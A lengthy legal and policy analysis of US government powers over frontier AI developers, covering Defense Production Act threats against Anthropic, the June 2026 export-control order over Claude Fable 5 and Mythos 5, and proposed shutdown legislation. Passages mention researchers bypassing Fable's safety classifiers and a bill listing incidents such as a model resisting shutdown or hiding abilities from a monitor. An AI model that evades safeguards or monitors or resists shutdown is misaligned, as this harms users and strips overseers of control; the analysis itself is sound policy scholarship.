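An agency that can't do without a model can order the developer to supply it instead of bargaining for it. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. At the meeting of 24 February 2026, Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might use the act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

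### The compulsory powers

Section 101 of the Act contains two powers over supply. The milder one is the rated order, which gives the government priority over other customers. Suppose a developer can answer 100 million requests a day and its customers already use 95 million. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 15 million a day, the developer must serve all of them and delay 10 million requests from other customers. The Pentagon still pays, and Commerce Department rules forbid the developer from charging more than it does for comparable orders. The developer must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, such as the cloud company whose computers it rents. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that agencies use this power routinely, including for software.

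The other power, allocation, lets the president decide who receives goods, services and the use of facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. Officials used it during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has documented that they have barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

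Section 705 covers information. It lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

| Power | Trigger | What the company must do | Penalty for wilful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order (section 101) | The order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Accept it and fill it ahead of other work | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
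| Allocation (section 101) | The same, plus a finding of scarcity if the government wants to control a material's general civilian distribution | Reserve, divert or limit what it supplies | The same |
| Information (section 705) | The government needs the information to administer the Act or to study industrial capacity | Report, open its records, testify | The same |

An ordinary rated order under section 101 requires neither a scarcity finding nor a declared emergency. The statute requires the scarcity finding only for controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, though the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a condition on section 101 generally.

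A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. The possibility of prison matters more to the executives who would have to refuse. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that defies that order risks much larger fines for contempt.

These powers may soon lapse. As of early December 2026, most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December, a date Congress set in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The House has since voted to renew the Act through 2031 as part of the annual defence policy bill (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). Senate leaders are now preparing to combine that bill with another stopgap, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026), but Congress has passed neither.

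The Act also lapsed on 30 September 2025, which left the power to issue priority ratings "in limbo", according to Inside Government Contracts. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that a lapse does not release companies from existing rated contracts. It therefore mainly prevents new orders. Section 705 allows information requests for two years after the Act ends, but the expiry clause doesn't list section 705 among the provisions that survive, so a company could contest a request made after a lapse.

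### The reporting rule of 2023 and 2024

The government used the Act on AI developers before Hegseth's threat, but only to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above every model then in public use. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

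The requirement took effect in early 2024. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Ben Buchanan, then the White House's special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The order gave officials no power to block the release of a model that did badly. If the tests revealed a danger, officials would have needed another law or the developer's cooperation to act on it.

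Republicans called even this "overreach", with some reason. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act or to study the industrial base, and safety tests of a commercial chatbot are not closely related to either purpose. But a government that may one day need to buy a model for defence has reason to study what it can do and whether thieves could take it. Courts never settled the matter. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while a Commerce Department proposal for quarterly reports was still unfinished. A later president could issue a similar order without new legislation, provided the Act is in force.

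### Four orders, from mild to severe

Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. The Act's reach therefore depends on how much the government's demand differs from what the developer already sells.

The mildest demand the government could make is for more access to an existing model on the developer's usual terms. The Pentagon might want this at the start of a war, when its use of the model could suddenly multiply. The Act plainly covers this demand, and constitutional objections would be weak, because the government pays for the service and the developer doesn't have to make or express anything new.

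A harder case is the same model without the usage policy, which is probably what Hegseth wanted. The government would argue that only the contract changes, since the weights and capabilities stay the same. Anthropic's own evidence that it has no technical means of enforcing the policy partly supports this argument. Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of what it sells, and that no customer can buy Claude without them. It could also cite a rule that lets a company turn away a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

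The Commerce Department can override that rule, or the government could rely on the phrase "upon such conditions" in the allocation power. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. The main argument against the government is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before the executive claims a vast power. The Supreme Court recently used this doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

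The rule about usual terms could make cooperative developers easier to compel than Anthropic. A company that agreed to "any lawful use" of its model to win a peacetime contract will struggle to argue in a later crisis that unrestricted use is not among its regular terms, at least for government buyers.

Free speech is probably not a strong defence against an order that overrides the usage policy. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because this regulated what the schools did rather than what they said. Selling a model to the military also looks like conduct rather than speech. Anthropic would have a better claim if it could show that officials issued the order to punish its public criticism. Judge Lin later found that they had taken other measures for that reason.

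Such an order would also achieve less than the Pentagon might expect, since Claude would still refuse whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse. So the government might go further and order Anthropic to retrain the model to remove those refusals.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker argues that if Congress wanted to make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency-management agency, FEMA, have taken the opposite view. The Act's text gives them some support, because its definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining Claude.

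The developer's past conduct could also matter. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when it handles classified material, so the government could argue that reducing refusals is a service the company already provides. Anthropic could answer that adjusting a model for intelligence analysts is different from making one that will select human targets.

Developers also commonly train versions of their models that rarely refuse requests, for their own safety tests, so the product the government wants may already exist. But the rules let a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A developer that keeps such a version in-house is therefore better protected than one that has supplied it to a customer.

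The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to carry out their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly authorises it to compel companies. A judge might still hesitate to make a company build something so opposed to its own design.

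Forced retraining also raises a more serious free-speech problem. Training determines what a model will and won't write, and the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle goes, and legal scholars disagree about whether it covers AI training. The answer may depend on which refusal the government wants removed, because making a model write propaganda is close to compelled speech, while making it guide a drone looks more like changing how a machine works.

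The most severe demand would be for an entirely new model, such as one small enough to run on a drone. Baker's objection is strongest here, and a developer that has never done custom work could say it doesn't offer that service. But the four companies with 2025 Pentagon awards might have trouble making that argument, because they had agreed to build prototypes.

Training a new model also depends on people the government can't compel. Section 101 exempts contracts of employment, so an order could bind the company while its researchers remained free to resign. A reluctant team could do mediocre work, and no one could prove it was deliberate. The government would do better to place rated orders for chips and cloud capacity, which Nvidia and Amazon already sell, and train its own model with willing staff. The Act clearly allows such orders, though finding enough of the right staff would be hard.

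### Why the Pentagon chose exclusion

Three days after Hegseth's threat, the administration had "apparently dropped" the Act in favour of the supply-chain designation, according to Lawfare. Outsiders can only guess at some of the officials' reasons, but several are easy to see.

By 27 February, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it had less need to compel another developer to supply it. Officials who believed Hegseth's claim about "many other vendors" had little reason to force one vendor to stay.

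The legal risk was also larger and would have arrived sooner. Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and asked for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. Losing in court would have denied the Pentagon the concession and made the Act a weaker threat against other companies. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the Pentagon as close to "unprecedented steps" that could set off a massive legal fight. The designation led to a legal fight anyway, but in the Washington case the designation rested on a statute that judges read with great deference to the Pentagon.

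Congress was a further complication because the Act was due to expire in September. Both parties had long supported it, but Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That consensus seems to have survived, since a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April to advance a renewal. The bill would limit section 101 to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies, though a president can declare a national emergency on his own authority.

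Finally, the Act is a surprisingly poor threat. Suppose a restriction is worth V to a developer, the courts have a probability q of upholding an order to drop it, and fighting the order costs C. A developer that gives in loses V. One that refuses and waits for the order loses q × V + C, so refusing is better whenever

(1 − q) × V > C

Suppose V is $500 million, C is $20 million and q is 70 percent. Giving in costs the developer $500 million, while refusing costs an expected $370 million. Refusing remains cheaper until the government's chance of winning reaches 96 percent. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the result is general: the order would take only what the developer would otherwise surrender voluntarily. Exclusion, by contrast, can add a new loss by driving away other customers.

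Managers might even find an order easier to accept than a voluntary concession. They could tell staff and customers that they had no choice, and the restriction would remain company policy everywhere else.

A developer has more reason to accept the deal on offer if an order might go beyond it. It could reasonably give up its usage policy to avoid possible retraining of its model, especially when nobody knows what a court would allow. Baker has observed that sometimes the "availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. The threat could also influence other companies. The Cato Institute's Jennifer Huddleston argued that action against Anthropic would signal to many others what the government was willing to do. Anthropic itself refused two days after hearing the threat.

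The administration has since used the Act more gently. In June Trump invoked it to relieve shortages in munitions production through voluntary agreements with industry, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). These agreements give participants some protection from antitrust law. Missile makers want to sell more missiles, so the government mostly needed to help them coordinate. The Act is much harder to use against a developer that objects to what the government wants to do with its technology.

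### Using the Act to stop a model

A government alarmed by a dangerous model might want to stop a developer from supplying it. Congress wrote the Act mainly to get things made, but the allocation power can also restrict sales. Commerce Department rules allow directives requiring a company to stop or reduce production of an item. In April 2020, FEMA used section 101 to hold back exports of masks and medical gloves so that American hospitals could have them.

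The mask precedent applies poorly to AI models, because masks were scarce and a dangerous model is worrying partly because it is easy to copy. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that there is no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting supply to civilian buyers. An official would have trouble arguing in court that a model is too dangerous for anyone to have and also that the military's supply of it is too small.

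The argument is more plausible for a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks, since the government might want to reserve the model's capacity for defenders. Government lawyers could also argue that the scarcity test applies only to a "material", and that cloud access to a model is a service. No court appears to have ruled on that reading.

Officials could try to crowd out civilian users by placing rated orders for all of a developer's capacity. At Anthropic's reported third-quarter sales rate, buying everything it sells would cost about $67 billion a year. That is more than double the $30.4 billion that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requested for all its work under the Act in fiscal 2027. Reserving a single model would cost less, but the developer would be earning money from the product the government feared. It could also keep training the next model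 unless a separate order covered the computers it trained on.

Even if courts accepted such a use, Congress might limit how long it could last. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would cap control of a material's civilian distribution at one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. Under that cap, the government could delay a model's release long enough for vulnerable software to be repaired, but could not ban the model permanently.

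### The limit on taking over a company

In April 1952, with a national steel strike about to begin and American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take control of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to do this.

No statute authorised Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize factories in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act did contain a power to requisition property at the time, but the administration had not followed its procedures, which government lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that part of the Act, Title II, lapse in 1953, and nothing in the current Act authorises the government to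 take over a company.

Lawyers now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A rated order for an existing model has clear authorisation. Putting officials in charge of Anthropic's laboratory would resemble what Truman did and would probably be unlawful without a new statute.

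An order to hand over the weights is harder to classify. The government could present it as an order for a product, but a developer that sells only access to its models could reply that it doesn't supply weights. If officials seized them, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation. The amount could be very large, since Anthropic was already worth $380 billion in February, according to Bloomberg Government, and most of that value comes from its models.

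*Youngstown* gives a developer less protection in practice than it gave the steel companies. The Court took eight weeks to rule, and the government held the mills for much of that time, but Truman could return them after the ruling. If officials copied a model's weights during a similar delay, a court could order them to delete every copy, but the developer would have no reliable way to check that they had.

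## Stopping a released model: the export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export-control law instead of the Defense Production Act to stop a model. Within five hours, Anthropic had taken its two newest models offline worldwide.

### From release to shutdown

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. Through Project Glasswing, the company had been giving Mythos to selected organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House threatened export controls over a case like this a couple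 of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer without any such threat.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still find nothing dangerous.

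Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round the safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to White House officials and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Senior officials met the next morning and were on the phone with Amodei by about 1:15 p.m. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that over three calls they urged him to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify that. The government set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company gave either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person'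 wherever located". Bloomberg obtained the wording, and News Times reprinted it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The order affected even the NSA, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. A developer that verified nationality could have kept its American customers. Such checks would make an order like this less disruptive, though they might also make officials more willing to issue one.

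On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable stayed offline until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models after 18 days.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Officials say Anthropic released Fable knowing that someone might bypass its safeguards, and then refused to act when someone did. A source familiar with the administration's thinking summed up the company's first response as "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". One official told Axios that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). This is a good argument for acting quickly, because even a short delay helps if defenders use it.

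Anthropic says the government had approved Fable's release and then offered only verbal evidence of a flaw. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It also says no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic later ran the same tasks on weaker models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, foreign attackers could have had the same help without Fable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

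The two sides disagree less about the refusal than it first seems. Anthropic confirmed in its statement that it did not think the flaw justified a recall, and denied only that it refused to resolve the problem. The two accounts could both be true if the company declined to withdraw Fable but offered to work on a fix. A reliable fix within 90 minutes was probably impossible.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the flaw was. Its tests show that Amazon's researchers obtained little that would help an attacker. The tests are weaker evidence about what a more determined user might have obtained by the same route, which officials had only hours to judge. But according to Anthropic, CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing office, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

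The flaw in Fable's safeguards cannot fully explain the order, which also covered Mythos, a version that already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the order partly to suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That concern would also explain why Lutnick restored Mythos first, even though it was the more dangerous version, since he could choose who received it.

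Hostility left over from the Pentagon dispute may also have motivated the order. Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. A White House official said the order and the dispute were unrelated. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic that spring, which makes simple revenge less likely, but months of distrust may have made officials slower to accept Amodei's assurances.

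### Weights, outputs and remote access

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without a public rule. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign person is unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

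The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers engineers on temporary work visas but not permanent residents.

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used it before, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

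Both powers require an export of something the department controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and any access to it. Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle asks Fable to check a program for errors. If only the weights are controlled, nothing has been exported, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. If dangerous outputs are controlled, whether an export has occurred depends on the answer she gets. If access itself is controlled, Anthropic needs a licence regardless of what she asks.

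The claim over weights is the strongest. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so sending them abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule. A control on weights would not restrict Fable's ordinary users, however. It would mainly affect foreign employees, including some needed to repair the safeguards. According to a Lawfare article, as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and such a ban would lock out most of the laboratories' engineers. The article probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents.

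Whether the regulations cover a model's outputs is harder to decide. They define "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they control some tools for cyberattacks. A detailed answer about building such a tool might qualify. But most answers would not, and Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any category of answer. To justify a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

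The claim over remote access is the most doubtful, and the order depended on it. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

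The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on thousands of a model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of what a model can do this way, giving it access may be close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make something a release.

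The Commerce Department therefore had a stronger case for concern than for jurisdiction. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do. That fear is a much better reason to restrict users linked to Chinese or Russian military intelligence than to restrict a Canadian law firm.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on them. Such lawsuits are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

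Anthropic complied despite these doubts. A wilful violation of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act. Suing might also have taken longer than negotiating, since Judge Lin took four weeks to suspend Trump's order against the company in March. A government with a weak legal case can therefore still stop a model for the first few weeks of a crisis, which may be long enough for its purposes.

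The order also gave the government more direct leverage than frightening customers away, because it forced Anthropic's best product off the market regardless of what customers thought. It hurt the government too, because American defenders, like users abroad, lost access to the model.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments when the controls ended. It says that they combine existing work with new proposals.

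| Commitment | What came before | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to new models and their safeguards | Nearly two years of joint testing before release | Wider access, with Anthropic staff working beside the testers |
| Rapid sharing of serious jailbreaks and misuse | Anthropic published its own reports on threats | Officials see those reports before publication |
| Joint security research | Shared work on testing | Dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing capacity |
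| A common, voluntary standard for developers | Amodei was already calling for binding rules | Tools and test methods for the government to use across the industry |

A promise is a concession only if the company would not otherwise have made it. The common standard was hardly a concession, since Anthropic wanted its rivals to face the same rules. Early access extended something the company already did. Anthropic probably gave up more by promising computing capacity and an early look at threat reports, though it might have offered both anyway to win back officials' trust.

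Anthropic's clearest concession was to train a new classifier for Fable that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, although it maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding requests more often, which made the product slightly worse for paying customers. The government compromised too. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, but they accepted much less.

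Lutnick's letter of 30 June described Anthropic's promises more broadly. The company was to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for current and future releases. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter set no criteria for reimposing them and no procedure for appeal. The promise to cooperate on future releases is the vaguest and may prove the most burdensome, because officials can decide later what it requires.

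On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said such reviews should not become the norm. It may have cooperated because of a new executive order on voluntary testing before release, or because it had just seen a competitor lose its best model overnight.

### The warning of October

In October Michael extended the threat to AI developers in general. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, and was responsible for the government's relationship with developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he agreed, in an interview with The Information, that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken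 model, and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

Michael said the administration would act urgently "should there ever be a real issue", which suggests an emergency power. But keeping companies in line is a much broader purpose than stopping a dangerous model. A developer that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next release has a reason to avoid quarrelling with them over anything else, including military contracts.

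He cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. Those limits show that the government can treat software as a security matter, but they also led to court decisions that treated published code as protected speech. A developer with less to lose from a long fight than Anthropic had in June might test the government's power in court.

### Proposals for a power to stop a model

Two bills would give the government clearer authority, and Amodei had proposed a third approach on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter.

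| | When the government could act | What it could do | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | The commerce secretary finds that foreign use could pose a serious security or foreign-policy risk | Require licences for remote access | The department must keep Congress informed about planned rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary finds that a listed incident has occurred | Order a proportionate response, up to shutdown | Reconsideration, then review by the D.C. Circuit |
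| Amodei's proposal | Outside testing indicates an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Block or reverse a release | Measures against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 in January, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips through the cloud. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said at the time that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". His statement counts against the order Lutnick issued five months later, which depends on those controls covering remote access. The bill was still waiting in the Senate in late June. If enacted, it would remove the order's biggest weakness, though the government would still have to show that a model is an item it can control.

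The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A developer that defied the order could be fined $20 million a day. That is about 11 percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter, so the fine alone might not force a developer to comply, but the government could also go to court.

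This bill would probably not have authorised the June order. The incidents it lists mostly involve a model acting against its developer's or operator's intentions, whereas Fable did what Amazon's researchers asked. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Officials could use its emergency power only after an incident had occurred, even if a model was likely to cause one. Lieu has acknowledged that the bill as written would not cover open-weight models, according to his office.

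The bill offers more choices than the June order did. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government needs intermediate options. The bill lists several for regulators to consider, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities and returning users to an earlier version. With these options in June, officials might have asked Anthropic to switch off only Fable's help with cybersecurity.

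Amodei went further than either bill by proposing that the government be able to stop a model before it caused harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a release only on those grounds. Critics could fairly say that Anthropic had asked for a power like the one Lutnick used. Anthropic answers that the order followed no transparent process or agreed technical standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

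Amodei's safeguards would be hardest to apply to a case like Fable's. Government testers and outside groups examined the model's own safeguards before release, and the disputed flaw emerged within days. An assessor who had cleared the model would have had to decide whether to reverse that judgment under the same time pressure and with the same incomplete evidence. Outside testing could make the decision fairer, but someone would still have to choose between leaving a possibly dangerous model online and withdrawing a possibly safe one while the tests were repeated.

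## Pre-release review and security clearances

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter took Fable offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler way for officials to examine such models. The order lets developers show the government a model with unusual hacking ability before others get it. This review gives officials some influence over when a model comes out and who uses it first. Because the tests are secret, it also makes security clearances more important.

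### How the order works

The order covers only cyber capabilities. Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, it is meant to give defenders, such as banks and utilities, a head start over attackers.

Pre-release review begins with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA sets a threshold and decides which models pass it, after consulting other officials such as the national cyber director. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model". Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that officials have no deadline for answering developers, and that developers have little ability to challenge the result.

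The NSA also has its own interests. It breaks into foreign networks, so it benefits from early access to every model that is strong at hacking. It is part of the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the review but leaves the details to a later framework.

The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together and which might include banks and utilities. The order sets no limit on the time between this release and the public one, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

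Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien say that 30 days may be too few for a thorough test, since outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Their colleague Theo Bearman also wanted the framework to specify how a developer must act on the findings before release, which the order does not do.

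Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it appears to, because another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers, including export controls, and a third states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer that felt forced into the review therefore could not sue the government for violating section 3(c).

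### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. In meetings on 4 August, officials described it to companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but the officials had no plans to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Open-weight models are exempt, though officials told companies they might add them later (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Officials from several agencies run the review and asked for models as close to release as possible. This would spare developers from handing over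 early versions but leave little time to fix serious problems.

During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. "Employees" would also have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review could disrupt a developer's research as well as delay its launch, because its researchers often use an unreleased model in their own work. It would also give the government some oversight of that internal use, though models the developer doesn't plan to release might never enter the process.

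Nolan reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. However, one of her sources said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework, and agreeing in principle to take part doesn't show that a company has submitted a model. The document was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it.

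The clearest case of a changed release, OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, came before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned an open launch but agreed to start with partners whose names it shared with officials, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the broad launch followed the next day, 13 days late. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before announcing it on 21 July, but gives no indication that this delayed it.

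### Whether the review is voluntary

Critics on the left and right say the framework isn't voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, calls it "voluntary" in name only, arguing that the export order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view.

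A developer that skips the review may still release its model and faces no penalty under the order, but declining has practical drawbacks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that a company outside the process may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early federal help with cybersecurity and becoming a trusted partner (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). A developer that declines also won't know whether its model counts as covered, because it can only find out by asking. It may also lose officials' goodwill. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

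There is also direct evidence of pressure. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models. OpenAI changed its GPT-5.6 launch at officials' request, against its stated preference. Two weeks earlier, officials had shown with Fable what could follow a refusal.

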